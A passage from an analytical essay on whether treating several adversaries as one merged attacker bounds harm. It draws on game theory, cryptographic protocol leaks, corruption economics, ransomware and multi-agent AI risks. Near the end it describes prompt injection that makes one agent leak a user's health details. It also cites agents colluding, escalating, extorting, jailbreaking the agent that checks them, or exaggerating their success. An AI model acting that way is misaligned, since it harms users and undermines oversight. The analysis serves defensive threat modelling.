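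In one important case, treating the attackers as one does not raise the estimate of harm. *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, 2026) studies a team that faces several independent adversaries. Each adversary's gain depends only on its own action and what the team does, and the team's loss is the sum of the adversaries' gains.

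With two adversaries, the loss then has the form L1(d, a1) + L2(d, a2), where a1 affects only the first term and a2 only the second. A merged attacker can therefore do no better than maximise each term separately, which the two adversaries would already do if each wanted to make its own term as large as possible.

In an example from the paper, two guards protect two sites from two intruders, who value the sites differently. Catching an intruder takes both guards, but one guard alone reduces what the intruder takes. At the equilibrium, each guard independently spends four-fifths of the time at the first site. Given the payoffs, the first intruder can then expect at most 0.16 and the second at most 0.48. A merged attacker who directs both can expect at most 0.64, the sum of the two.

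When losses add up like this, treating the adversaries separately also takes less work. Ten adversaries with five actions each have 50 actions to check one at a time, but a merged attacker would have nearly ten million combinations of actions. Maddila and colleagues used this additive structure to find approximate equilibria without an exponential increase in the work.

Some pairs at the example company might be like this. If the hacker steals customer records while the bookkeeper diverts small payments, and neither makes the other's job easier or harder, the company can add up the two losses. It can't do so for the coder and the reviewer, because a backdoor causes much more harm if the reviewer lets it through.

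### Why a correct limit can lead to the wrong choice

Suppose the company has met all five conditions and calculated M(d) correctly for two defences, A and B. The losses can be in any unit.

| Defence | Loss against the merged attacker | Loss against separate adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 |
| B | 12 | 2 |

If the company compares only the upper limits, it chooses A. When the adversaries are separate, the limits are too high by different amounts (2 for A and 10 for B), as with isolation and cross-checking.

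Let c be the probability that the adversaries collude fully, and suppose for simplicity that otherwise they don't collude at all. The expected loss is 10c + 8(1 − c) = 8 + 2c with A, and 12c + 2(1 − c) = 2 + 10c with B. B has the lower expected loss when 2 + 10c < 8 + 2c, which means c < 0.75. A has the lower expected loss only if the company thinks full collusion is more than three times as likely as no collusion.

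Let g be what the company gains by choosing B if the adversaries are separate (here 6), and let h be what it loses by choosing B if they are united (here 2). B is better on average when c is less than g/(g + h). In the earlier choice between isolation and cross-checking, g was $300,000 and h was $400,000, so the threshold was three in seven. The upper limits supply only h, so a company that looks only at them is missing g.

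A cautious company might instead compare how much it could regret each choice. Choosing A loses 6 more than necessary if the adversaries turn out to be separate, and choosing B loses 2 more than necessary if they turn out to be united. B is more cautious by this measure because its largest possible regret is smaller, although A has the lower upper limit. Between isolation and cross-checking, isolation has both the lower upper limit and the smaller possible regret, at $300,000 against $400,000. So even a company that refuses to estimate probabilities can't assume that the defence with the lowest upper limit is the conservative choice.

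### The case for going by the worst case anyway

A defender of the worst-case rule can reply that nobody knows c. AI agents haven't worked in companies long enough for anyone to calculate how often they collude, and results from the experiments with private channels vary between models. A threshold of 0.75 sounds high, but the company's estimate of c might be little more than a guess. If the company chooses A, its expected loss won't exceed 10, whatever c is, though the loss will be 6 higher than it needed to be if the adversaries are separate.

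Whether that is worthwhile depends a lot on what losses of 10 and 12 would mean. If a loss of 12 would bankrupt the company, then 12 is too low a figure, because bankruptcy is much worse than a loss slightly larger than 10. If the company instead counts bankruptcy as a loss of 100, the expected loss with B becomes 2 + 98c, and B is better only if c is below about 6 percent. With accurate loss figures, the company can compare averages as usual, without a special rule for irreversible harm, and the comparison favours A unless collusion is quite unlikely.

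But this argument for A works only if the smallest loss that would bankrupt the company lies between 10 and 12. If the company could survive both losses, the risk of bankruptcy gives it no reason to prefer A. If any loss above 9 would bankrupt it, a united attack would do so with either defence. A's lower maximum loss is worth very little in that case, and B is far better if the adversaries are separate. People who appeal to catastrophic stakes should therefore say which losses are catastrophic and check that the defence they favour prevents them.

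A better argument for the worst-case rule is that c may depend on the defence. Suppose the adversaries gain roughly what the company loses. Joining forces then gains them only 2 against A, but 10 against B. If they can find out which defence the company uses, they have more reason to organise against B, and the company can't use the same value of c for both. If nobody would bother to collude against A, B is better only while the probability of collusion against B is below 60 percent, rather than 75. That isn't a huge change, but the probability itself may have changed too. Evidence about how often adversaries colluded when they had little to gain would then be a poor guide to what they would do against B.

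The same disagreement exists in cryptography. Garay and colleagues report the criticism that traditional security definitions are too pessimistic because they ignore incentives, which leads designers to guard against very unlikely attacks. Their framework still uses a worst case. They compare two insecure protocols by the most an attacker could gain from each, so they would also rank A above B if the entries for the merged attacker were the attacker's gains. But they account for what the attacker wants and what an attack costs, including the cost of corrupting each participant. When the cost is high enough, they could prove some protocols secure that no designer could secure against an attacker who ignores costs.

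Most of their results need only bounds on how much the attacker gains from a breach, and only one requires the exact gains. Similarly, to choose between A and B on average loss, the company needs to know only whether c is above or below 0.75. There may be good evidence for that even when nobody could defend a precise figure.

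## Can a system withstand the merged attacker and still fail against separate ones?

Yes, if withstanding the merged attacker means passing the standard security test in cryptography. Alon and colleagues built a small protocol that passes this test against any two of its three participants working together. Yet one malicious participant can use it to reveal another's secret to the third, who takes no part in the attack. This example doesn't contradict the upper limit M(d), because the test doesn't measure total loss.

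### How cryptographers decide that a protocol is secure

The parties in a secure multiparty computation keep their inputs private, but the definition of security can't require that they learn nothing about one another's inputs, because the result may reveal something. If two colleagues compute their average salary, each can work out what the other earns, even with a perfect protocol.

That is why the standard test compares the protocol with an ideal world, where a trusted intermediary does the computing and tells each party only what it is supposed to learn. In the ideal world, an attacker can only choose its own parties' inputs and read their outputs. The protocol is secure if someone with only those two powers could convincingly imitate everything the attacker saw in the real run, and if the honest parties' results also match. An attacker who could have made up the whole record without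 running the protocol has learned nothing extra from it.

The attacker may submit false inputs. No intermediary could stop people from lying about their own salaries, so cryptographers don't count a result as a flaw in the protocol if a liar could also have achieved it in the ideal world. This allowance is reasonable, but it also lets the leaky protocol pass.

### A vote that leaks

Alon and colleagues describe their example in bits, but it is easier to follow as a story. Suppose A and B are directors who have voted on a merger, and C chairs the board. C calls a meeting if A and B disagree or if C wants one. Let a and b be the votes of A and B, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let c be 1 if C wants a meeting.

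C should learn only (a XOR b) OR c, while A and B should learn nothing. XOR gives 1 when two bits differ, and OR gives 1 when at least one bit is 1. If C wants a meeting, the answer is 1 however the directors voted, so C should learn nothing about their votes.

The protocol has three steps:

1. A picks a random bit a1 and sends B the bit a2 = a XOR a1. B picks a random bit b2 and sends A the bit b1 = b XOR b2.
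2. A sends C the bit a1 XOR b1, and B sends C the bit a2 XOR b2.
3. C takes the XOR of the two bits it received. The random bits cancel, which leaves a XOR b. C then combines this with c to get the answer.

Suppose A voted yes, B voted no and C wants a meeting, so a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1. If A picks a1 = 0 and B picks b2 = 1, then a2 = 1 and b1 = 1. A sends C a 1 and B sends C a 0. The XOR of the two is 1, so C learns that A and B disagreed.

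But C wasn't supposed to see that. The protocol gives C the value of a XOR b in every run, even when C's own wish for a meeting has already settled the answer.

| Does C want a meeting? | The two votes | What C should learn | What C sees on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Same | 0 | 0 |
| No | Different | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | Same | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | Different | 1 | 1 |

C still doesn't know how either director voted. Suppose A is malicious and tells C, "I voted yes." C knows that the directors disagreed, so C can infer that B voted no. A has exposed B's vote without knowing what it was, because the only bit A received from B was b1, which looks random to anyone who doesn't know b2.

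C was semi-honest throughout, since it entered its true input, followed every step and read what it received. With a trusted intermediary, A could still have told C how A voted, but C would have learned only that and the answer, 1, so B's vote would have stayed secret. The protocol therefore fails against a malicious A and a separate, semi-honest C.

A merged attacker that controls both A and C also learns B's vote from this protocol. But in the ideal world it could have entered c = 0 instead of c = 1. The intermediary would then have returned a XOR b, and the attacker, who knows a, could have worked out b. The protocol passes because the attacker learns nothing from it that it couldn't have learned in the ideal world.

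The system also passes the test against the other coalitions. B and C are in the same position as A and C. A and B receive nothing from C, so they can't learn its input. If the attacker controls only A, C counts as honest, and the test ignores whatever C learns. The test therefore ignores the leak if C is honest and allows it if the attacker controls C. The leak counts as a failure only if the analyst treats C as a separate party that reads everything but doesn't lie.

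### Why this doesn't break the upper limit

Suppose C wants a meeting and B was equally likely to vote either way. The chance of naming B's vote correctly is then as follows.

| Who is trying | After the protocol | With the intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Merged attacker controlling A and C | 1 | 1 |
| Semi-honest C, after a malicious A has told it everything A knows | 1 | 1/2 |

The merged attacker does at least as well as the separate parties in each column, as the proof of the upper limit requires. But the security test compares the two columns. A stronger attacker can do more with the protocol and also more with the intermediary, which serves as the benchmark, so the difference between them may shrink. Here it shrinks from 1/2 to 0.

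If B simply counts an exposed vote as a loss, the merged attacker causes that loss and M(d) includes it. The merged attacker is an unsafe stand-in for separate ones only when the defender counts loss above a benchmark that depends on the attacker. Cryptographers can't easily give up such a benchmark, because without one they would have to reject every protocol whose result reveals anything.

### Is the leak only a technicality?

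This anomaly has an earlier two-party version. Hazay and Lindell (2010), in *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security*, note that a protocol can be secure against malicious parties but not against semi-honest ones, contrary to what most people would expect. They attribute this to a technicality and propose a small fix, letting the semi-honest party change its input too.

With that repair, C could also have entered 0 in the ideal world, and the board's protocol would pass. The definitions would agree, but C would still find out how B voted.

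Hazay and Lindell's repair can be defended for this protocol. A chair who wants a meeting already knows the answer, so C loses nothing by lying to the intermediary. Even in the ideal world, then, only C's unwillingness to lie protects B's vote. Still, many people who would never lie on a form would read a letter left open on their desk, and B might reasonably want protection from a chair like that.

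Alon and colleagues give another example, with five participants, in which the semi-honest party doesn't need to lie. Two participants, P and Q, each enter a password, and a third supplies a secret document. If the passwords match, P and Q each receive one half of the document, scrambled so that neither half is useful alone. If the passwords differ, both receive random text. The last two participants each hold part of a decryption key.

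In the protocol, Q first sends P its encrypted password. P and Q then each submit an encrypted password with a label showing whose it is. Alon and colleagues deliberately added a bad rule that gives Q both halves of the document if both submissions carry Q's label and the same password. So a malicious P that doesn't know the password can copy Q's encrypted message and submit it as its own. P gets nothing useful, but Q, which has followed every instruction, now has the whole document.

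With an intermediary, P would have had to guess the password. A merged attacker that controls P and Q knows it from Q, so it could have entered the right password for both and collected both halves. The protocol passes the test again despite the leak, because the test assumes that P and Q pool their knowledge. It passes even if the attacker has to enter Q's true password and can break the rules only through P.

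An engineer is unlikely to write that rule by accident, so the example is weak evidence about how often such flaws occur. But it proves that a system can be secure against one attacker who controls both parties and still be insecure against the same two parties acting separately.

Security against separate attackers doesn't guarantee security against a merged one either, so a defender who wants both has to check for both. Suppose two of three participants are to receive the same random bit and the third is to receive nothing. Alon and colleagues show that a protocol can do this safely against a malicious party and a separate semi-honest one, but that no protocol can do it against a single attacker who controls one malicious party and one semi-honest party.

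### Leaks in ordinary protocols

The board's protocol is a toy, but standard protocols can also leak to honest parties. In the protocol of Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, each participant splits its input into shares and gives one to everybody. If the protocol tolerates t malicious participants, any t + 1 shares can rebuild an input. In a group of nine that tolerates two, the two malicious members have only two shares of each honest member's input, too few to rebuild it. But if they send all their shares to an honest member, that member has three shares of every input and can rebuild them all.

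Alon and colleagues doubt that having honest members delete what they weren't meant to receive is a reliable solution. Physical storage can be hard to erase completely, and a member may not know what to erase. Malicious participants usually have some freedom in how they word or randomise their legitimate messages, and they can use it to hide other people's secrets in those messages. They can even split a secret among several honest members, so that nobody notices it until someone gains access to those members' records.

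Sometimes the protocol itself leaks private data. *Attaining GOD Beyond Honest Majority With Friends and Foes*, by Hegde, Koti and colleagues, concerns guaranteed output delivery ("GOD"), which means that the honest parties get their results whatever the attacker does. It reports that most small-group protocols with this guarantee use an emergency procedure. When the participants detect cheating, they identify one participant who must be honest and send that participant all their inputs, unencrypted. The usual definition of security allows this. An attacker could presumably cheat in order to get caught, and so force everyone to hand their data to a competitor.

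Laud and Pankova, in *Securing Multiparty Protocols against the Exposure of Data to Honest Parties*, report a subtler case from a published three-party protocol. One party generates an encryption key and gives it to a second party, which encrypts a secret with it and sends the ciphertext to a third. If the first party deliberately picks a weak key, the third can decrypt the secret. The first party learns nothing because it never sees the ciphertext. For a similar but simpler protocol, Laud and Pankova give a low-overhead remedy: the party with the secret adds its own randomness to the key.

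Hegde and colleagues suggest that an attacker might inform somebody else because someone pays for it. Laud and Pankova point out that the recipient must then protect the data or go to great trouble to remove it. A rival firm could want to impose that burden.

They also proved that, under their definition, a protocol that is secure in the ordinary sense is also safe from leaks to honest parties if the attacker only listens and never breaks the rules. If the attacker can break the rules, the protocol may not be safe from these leaks.

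### What it takes to protect against both

Designers could count every semi-honest participant as malicious and choose a protocol that tolerates more attackers. This would prevent the leak of shares in the group of nine, but not the leak in the board's protocol, which already tolerates two malicious parties out of three. It can also make the requirements impossible to meet. With four participants, no protocol can guarantee results for every function if two are malicious, although a protocol can do so if one is malicious and another is semi-honest.

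Alon and colleagues found that, against attackers with realistic computing power and under standard cryptographic assumptions, every function has a protocol with guaranteed results if and only if 2t + h\* < m. Here m is the number of participants, t is the number who are malicious, and h\* is the number of semi-honest participants who might pool what they see. The malicious participants may send the semi-honest ones anything, but the semi-honest ones don't help them in return.

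The condition suffices because the participants split the result into shares, and any m − t shares are enough to rebuild it. If the t malicious participants refuse to help, the rest still have enough shares. The malicious and semi-honest participants together hold t + h\* shares, so they can't rebuild the result early as long as t + h\* < m − t, which is the same condition rearranged. A group of nine can include up to four semi-honest members if two others are malicious, but only two if three others are malicious.

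When the condition fails, some functions have no safe protocol, and the proof for three participants shows why. Suppose A and C each have a secret, and B has a fingerprint of each secret, a value that is easy to compute from the secret but practically impossible to reverse. All three should receive both secrets if the secrets match the fingerprints, and nothing otherwise.

At the start, A and B together can't recover both secrets, because they have only the fingerprint of C's. C and B together can't either, because they have only the fingerprint of A's. By the end, both pairs can. At some step in between, one pair must have a better chance of recovering both secrets than the other. Suppose that pair is A and B. A follows the rules up to that step, then stops and sends B everything it has seen. B now has a better chance of recovering both secrets than C has. This couldn't happen with an intermediary,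 because either A enters its real secret and C gets the result too, or A enters a false one and B gets nothing. In a protocol with r rounds, the gap between the two pairs' chances must reach at least about 1/(2r + 1) at some step, or roughly 1 in 21 for ten rounds.

That argument doesn't rule out every task for three participants. Alon, Beimel and Omri (2023) showed that safe protocols against one malicious and one semi-honest party exist for a large class of functions that take two inputs and give all three participants a yes-or-no result. They also found a large class of functions for which protocols with few rounds can't work.

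Hegde and colleagues built what they believe is the first practical protocol for the four-party case. Each multiplication requires 7 units of communication during the computation, compared with 3 for the best protocol that falls back on an honest participant. The preparation requires 3,110 units, compared with 2. In their tests, the protocol still settled a set of payments between banks in 15 seconds and ran two neural networks on private data in 6 and 10 seconds. Those times seem tolerable for banks that don't want to show their accounts to each other.

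### A single attacker that arrives later

The merged attacker can still be useful here if the analyst changes when it takes control of participants. A static attacker chooses its victims before the protocol starts, while an adaptive attacker can choose them during the protocol, using what it has learned, and can also take over a participant after the protocol ends.

Suppose an adaptive attacker controls A from the beginning of the board's protocol but leaves C alone. C enters 1 because it wants a meeting. After the run, the attacker takes over C and finds a XOR b in its records. Since the attacker already knows a, it learns B's vote. In the ideal world, C has already handed its 1 to the intermediary by the time the attacker takes over. The attacker finds only the answer 1 and can no longer enter 0 instead, so it can't learn B's vote. The protocol therefore fails the test.

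Alon and colleagues generalise this by showing that a protocol secure against an adaptive attacker that can take over t + h\* participants is also secure against t malicious participants who leak to h\* semi-honest ones. A defender can therefore sometimes restore the guarantee by modelling a suitably stronger single attacker instead of separate adversaries.

Canetti and colleagues use an even simpler protocol to show how much timing can matter. A dealer sends one bit to a first receiver and then another bit to a second receiver. An attacker that chooses its victims in advance, and can't choose the second receiver, gains nothing it couldn't have gained if the bits had gone through an intermediary. An adaptive attacker can take over the first receiver, read its bit, and take over the dealer only if that bit is 1, in time to change the second bit to 0. This wouldn't work with an intermediary,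 because the dealer would have handed in both bits before anyone could read either. Canetti and colleagues also prove that, against attackers that break the rules, adaptive security is strictly harder to achieve whenever there are three or more participants.

This repair has drawbacks because adaptive security is much harder to prove and needs either reliable deletion of data or more complicated encryption. It also counts all t + h\* participants as potentially malicious. That brings back the problem with four participants, where a general protocol with guaranteed results can't tolerate two malicious participants, whether or not the attacker is adaptive. Alon and colleagues think adaptive security is more than many applications need.

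### Limits on what adversaries learn from one another

Some security goals make no sense if there is only one attacker. In a sealed-bid auction, the organiser may want to stop two dishonest bidders from using the auction software to signal to each other. A merged attacker that controls both bidders already knows both bids, so it has no need to signal. Software that lets bidders hide messages in their random choices would therefore pass a test against the merged attacker.

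In *Universally Composable Security With Local Adversaries*, Canetti and Vald (2012) argue that a centralised adversary is adequate for goals such as keeping inputs secret and results correct under a coordinated attack, but not for any goal that restricts what separate adversaries can learn from each other. Such goals include freedom from collusion, separation in time, and some forms of anonymity, deniability and confinement (keeping information inside one part of a system). They show that the formal models of the time couldn't express these goals, and propose a model with several local adversaries.

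Making that attacker adaptive would not obviously help with the auction. Once it controls both bidders, it can compare their records, so the analysis again leaves out what one bidder told the other.

Having several adversaries on paper isn't always enough either. As Laud and Pankova explain, Canetti and Vald's model lets a single outside observer collect what all the adversaries have seen. If an analyst treats each honest party as one of those adversaries, the observer gets every share of every secret and can rebuild them all. Even sound protocols that rely on splitting secrets would then fail. For their own purpose, Laud and Pankova had to keep the adversaries' records apart to the end. (Other models aim to preserve whatever separation the adversaries had before the protocol, which matters more when alliances are partial.)

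### AI agents with different users' secrets

Suppose three people use AI agents to plan a holiday together. Ann's agent has access to her budget, Ben's has access to his medical appointments, and a hacker has taken over Carla's. The hacked agent sends the group a message that leads Ben's agent to tell Ann's agent why Ben is unavailable on certain dates. Carla's agent never sees that reply, so the hacker learns nothing, and Ann has done nothing wrong. But Ben has lost some privacy, because Ann now knows about his health.

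One lesson from the cryptographic results applies here even without the mathematics. A rule that only forbids attackers from learning a user's secrets misses the leak. A security test can miss it too, if the company gives one team of testers the logins for all three agents and asks what they can discover. The testers already know about the appointments, so they may not report that Ann's agent has found out. The company would do better to list who may know each secret and count every case where it reaches anyone else. Then the loss no longer depends on what the attacker could have learned anyway, and the merged attacker's figure can again serve as an upper limit if the usual conditions hold.

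The condition 2t + h\* < m doesn't carry over because it relies on splitting secrets into shares. An agent that manages someone's calendar normally has the whole calendar in readable form, so one compromised agent is enough to expose it, however many honest agents there are.

There is also usually no exact ideal world to compare with. The board could write down the one bit that C was meant to learn, but it is much harder to specify what Ann's agent should learn about Ben while they settle on a week in June. His agent might be right to mention an appointment in some conversations and wrong to mention it in others. The adaptive repair is similarly hard to apply, because it depends on a moment after which nobody can change an input, and negotiating agents keep revising their offers.

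A semi-honest party is also a doubtful model of an AI agent. In the friends-and-foes setting, a malicious participant can send C anything, and C will keep following the protocol. But a language model may follow instructions in a message, so the text that leaks a secret to Ann's agent could also tell the agent to pass the secret on. If the agent obeys, the defender faces something closer to the merged attacker.

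Leaked information may be easier to delete from agents than from the participants cryptographers have in mind. The operator can shut down the copy that read about Ben's appointments and start another with an empty context, which nobody can do with a director who has found out how a colleague voted. But the operator has to notice the leak first, and by then the agent may have written the appointments into a shared log or told Ann.

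## Which harms arise because adversaries are not united?

The leaks to honest participants depended on what each adversary knew, but other harms depend on what each one wants. A thief who plans to keep stealing from a company has a reason not to put it out of business. Two thieves who don't cooperate have much less reason to hold back, because either may take what the other leaves behind. Each may do damage that a single thief would have avoided.

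More generally, a single attacker with its own goal holds back when going further would defeat that goal. Rivals hold back less, because each suffers only part of the damage from going too far, and the rest falls on the other rivals and the victim.

### Two officials and two permits

In *Corruption*, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) treated corrupt officials as businesses that set prices. A small example shows why it matters whether the officials set them together. Suppose anyone who wants to open a shop must pay bribes for a building permit and a fire permit. The value of opening varies among shopkeepers and is spread evenly between 0 and 1, in units of $10,000. If the two bribes add up to p, everyone who values opening at more than p will pay, which is a share 1 − p of shopkeepers.

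An official who controls both permits collects p(1 − p) per shopkeeper. This is highest when p is 1/2, so half the shops open and the official collects 1/4.

When a different official controls each permit, the building official charges p1 and the fire official charges p2. The building official collects p1(1 − p1 − p2), which is highest when p1 = (1 − p2)/2. Likewise, the fire official collects the most when p2 = (1 − p1)/2. Both conditions hold only if each charges 1/3. The shopkeeper then pays 2/3 in total, and only a third of the shops open.

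When the building official raises the bribe, some shopkeepers give up, and the fire official loses their bribes too. An official who controlled both permits would count that loss, but the building official has no reason to. If both officials charged 1/4, each would collect 1/8 instead of 1/9. But if one charges 1/4, the other can collect about 0.14 by charging 3/8, so they would need a way to enforce that agreement.

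The shopkeepers' loss is the money they pay plus the value of the shops that never open.

| Who controls the permits | Total bribe | Share of shops that open | Money collected | Shopkeepers' total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One official who wants money | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Two officials with one permit each | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Two officials who can each issue both permits | 0 | All | 0 | 0 |
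| One official who wants to do as much harm as possible | No sale | None | 0 | 0.5 |

Officials who control one permit each together collect less money than a single official who controls them all, but they do more harm. A defender who counted only stolen money would conclude that splitting up the permits had helped. The harm also grows with the number of officials. If a shop needs ten permits from ten officials, each charges 1/11, and only one shop in eleven opens.

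The result reverses if the officials offer the same thing. Olken explains in *Corruption Lecture*, a set of course notes, that officials who can each issue the same permit will undercut one another until the bribe is zero, provided they compete on price. So the defender has to know both whether adversaries are divided and whether the victim needs to satisfy all of them or only one.

### Bribes on the road to Aceh

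In *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, Olken and Barron (2009) tested this view of corruption on truck drivers in Indonesia. Surveyors rode along on 304 trips to and from the province of Aceh and recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station staff. On an average trip, a driver passed about 20 checkpoints and paid roughly 70 US cents at each. Officers mentioned a specific violation in only 21 of 5,387 checkpoint payments, so these were more like tolls than bribes to escape a fine. Including weigh stations, convoys and protection fees, illegal payments came to about $40 a trip, or 13 percent of the trip's cost.

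Around the time of the study, the government withdrew more than 30,000 soldiers and police from Aceh under a peace agreement, and many checkpoints closed. The roads also ran through North Sumatra, a neighbouring province where the number of troops did not change. Olken and Barron could therefore see how officers in North Sumatra responded when drivers had fewer people to pay in Aceh.

For every 10 percent fall in the number of checkpoints on a trip, the officers in North Sumatra raised the average bribe by about 5 to 8 percent (an elasticity of −0.54 to −0.81).

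According to Olken, if one organisation had set all the bribes, it would have kept the total for the trip the same, so the average would have risen by about 10 percent. If something else, such as custom, had fixed the bribes, the average wouldn't have changed. The actual rise was in between, which suggests that the officers responded to what drivers paid elsewhere but didn't act as a single organisation. Olken and Barron call the result consistent with double marginalisation, the economists' term for sellers along a chain each adding a monopoly price of their own.

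The permit example gets the direction right but not the size. With 20 independent officials, it predicts a rise of about 9.5 percent. Real drivers may respond to prices differently from the example's imaginary shopkeepers. Olken and Barron also found that drivers and officers settled part of the price by bargaining on the spot, rather than officers just announcing it. Checkpoints near the end of a trip collected more, since a driver who has nearly arrived has more to lose by turning back.

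The data may also not represent all the traffic on those roads, because the trucks came from firms that agreed to take part. And since the surveyors could ride only on trips that took place, the data leave out the harm from any trips that high bribes prevented. In the permit example, harm of this kind was half of the harm that the two separate officials did.

### The case for a monopoly in crime

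*Defense of Organized Crime* (Buchanan, 1972) argues that the police may have some reason to prefer organised crime to disorganised crime if rivals can do more harm than a single organisation. Economists usually object to monopolies because they sell less than competing firms would, but selling less is an advantage when the product is harmful. Buchanan also pointed out that extra police spending eventually brings smaller and smaller reductions in crime, and that the police can watch and control a few large groups more cheaply than many small ones.

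This mechanism differs somewhat from the one with the permits. A single permit seller increased sales, from a third of the shopkeepers to a half, and the shopkeepers were better off. A single drug seller reduces sales, and the buyers pay more, although their neighbours may be safer.

Car thieves also get in one another's way. Each extra theft leads a few more owners to buy alarms and perhaps brings another patrol car to the district. This makes stealing harder for every thief, but the one who stole the car bears only a small part of that burden. A syndicate that ran all the thieves would bear all of it, so it might steal fewer cars.

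Buchanan's argument assumes that the syndicate can do only what its members could already do. If it also lets them combine their skills, or earns enough to bribe the police chief, it may do more harm than the rivals it replaced. The experiments in which attackers combined two language models show how large the effect of combining skills can be. His argument is a reason to check both how much harm uniting prevents and how much it adds, but it doesn't show that organised crime is usually the lesser evil.

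### The Change Healthcare ransom

A ransomware attack in 2024 shows what can happen when a victim pays one criminal and another still has the data. Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files and sell the key. They often steal the files as well and charge for a promise not to publish them. In many gangs, a core group supplies the software and handles payments, while partners called affiliates break into victims' systems for a share of the ransom.

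Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth Group company, processes insurance claims and payments for much of the American health system. Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, told Congress that intruders used stolen login details on 12 February 2024 to enter a remote-access portal without multi-factor authentication. They copied data, and on 21 February they encrypted the company's systems. The company disconnected what it could, and pharmacies and hospitals across the country had trouble getting claims processed. The ransomware group ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, claimed responsibility for the attack.

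On 1 March, a bitcoin address linked to ALPHV received 350 bitcoin, then worth about $22 million. Two days later, someone using the name "notchy" complained on a criminal forum that ALPHV had kept all the money. Notchy claimed to be the affiliate behind the attack and to have four terabytes of the stolen data.

On 5 March, ALPHV's website displayed a notice that police had seized it. Britain's National Crime Agency, whose logo appeared on the notice, denied any involvement. Security researchers concluded that ALPHV had faked the notice so it could disappear with the ransom.

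In April, a newer group called RansomHub listed Change Healthcare as a victim and demanded payment. It said that it had the data and ALPHV did not, and it published samples. On 22 April, UnitedHealth confirmed that it had paid a ransom to try to protect patients' data. On 1 May, Witty confirmed to senators that the ransom was $22 million.

Some of this account comes from the criminals themselves. Nobody has publicly established that ALPHV cheated notchy, or how RansomHub got the data. Notchy may have taken it there, or the two groups may have shared members. The second demand is well documented, but UnitedHealth has publicly confirmed only one payment.

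The dispute between the criminals probably made the second demand more likely. A gang that plans to attack more companies has a reason to keep its promises, because victims won't pay if they expect the data to be published anyway. But an affiliate who has received nothing and still has a copy of the data can only make money from the job by demanding another ransom. The case doesn't prove that the harm required a division between the criminals, since a single gang about to retire could also have taken the ransom and asked for more.

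For a victim deciding whether to pay to keep stolen data private, it is optimistic to assume a single attacker, because that implies whoever takes the money controls every copy. If the victim thinks there is a one-in-three chance that somebody else has a copy and will publish it anyway, a promise not to publish is worth at most two-thirds of what it would be worth from a lone attacker.

The attackers' gain was also a poor measure of the harm. UnitedHealth put the cost of the attack in 2024 at about $3 billion, and the ransom was less than 1 percent of that. The $3 billion doesn't include what clinics and pharmacies lost while they couldn't get paid. The company later estimated that the attack had affected about 190 million people.

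### AI agents that get in each other's way

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) classifies the failures of groups of AI agents by the agents' goals. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict is a failure between agents whose goals differ but overlap, and it includes any outcome that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, as when two shops' pricing programs keep prices high.

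The officials with one permit each are in conflict by this definition, since both would gain if they both charged less. A merged attacker has one goal and one plan, so it can't miscoordinate or be in conflict with itself. An analyst who assumes a merged attacker with an ordinary criminal goal will therefore look mainly for collusion.

Collusion does deserve attention. Hammond and colleagues cite research finding that profit margins at German petrol stations rose by 28 percent in some markets with only two competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms. Rivalry had protected drivers because they needed only one of the two stations, just as it protected the shopkeepers when either official could issue both permits.

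Other harms need neither collusion nor bad intentions. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, AI assistants reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that their users can choose later. Each assistant does its job well, but together they fill the restaurants with bookings that nobody will keep. A single assistant acting for all the diners would have no reason to do this. Hammond and colleagues point out that making each agent serve its own user faithfully won't prevent conflict if the users want different things.

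They also tested miscoordination by training one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. A separate model described road scenes to both, and each chose what its car should do. The cars failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 when the copies had no special training.

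Both drivers wanted to let the ambulance through. A single driver who controlled both cars and wanted to block it could have done so every time, so modeling one merged attacker covers this harm if analysts look for it. But they wouldn't think to look if every attacker on their list wanted something from the ambulance. The comparison pair in the experiment had no special training, so some of the extra failures may come from the training itself rather than from the clash between the two rules. The experiment also tested only what happens when conventions differ, not how often they would differ on real roads.

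Hammond and colleagues rely on two older studies for their discussion of conflict. Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested 15 language models on a benchmark called GovSim, in which several agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent gains in the short term by taking more, but the resource collapses if the group takes too much. Even the best models sustained the resource in only 54 percent of cases. In earlier work on such dilemmas, once one agent began to take too much, others often did the same.

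In the other study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put AI agents in charge of eight imaginary countries. All five models they tested escalated to some degree, even when the scenario started neutral and peaceful options were available, and the countries entered arms races.

An agent that owned the whole lake would have good reason to leave some fish in it, and one that ruled all eight countries would have nobody to arm against. A merged attacker with an ordinary goal would therefore avoid these kinds of harm. But as Hammond and colleagues report the two studies, neither compared separate agents with a single agent in control. A single model might also have emptied the lake through bad arithmetic, and the aggression in the war game may come partly from what the models learned in training. So although the agents did badly, the studies don't show how much of the damage came from their being separate.

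The models in all three experiments are also old now. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They don't expect the same of conflict, since a more capable agent is better at getting what it wants at others' expense. For example, they mention that one AI system could extort another by threatening to hack it and limit its computing resources.

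Something similar could happen within the example company. The coder might get credit for every update that goes live, and the reviewer for every flaw it catches. Neither has a goal of harming the company, but the coder would benefit if the reviewer stopped working properly.

In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) give an example of what they call an emergent insider threat, in which an agent attacks the agent that checks its work because their objectives partly conflict. It might use a jailbreak (a message written to get round a model's safeguards). In a milder version, an agent exaggerates its success so that the checker won't undo its work. The researchers found that the multi-agent guide from OWASP, which publishes security guidance for software developers, covered deception by compromised or impersonated agents, but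 not threats that arise on their own from competing objectives.

### Could a merged attacker stage all of this?

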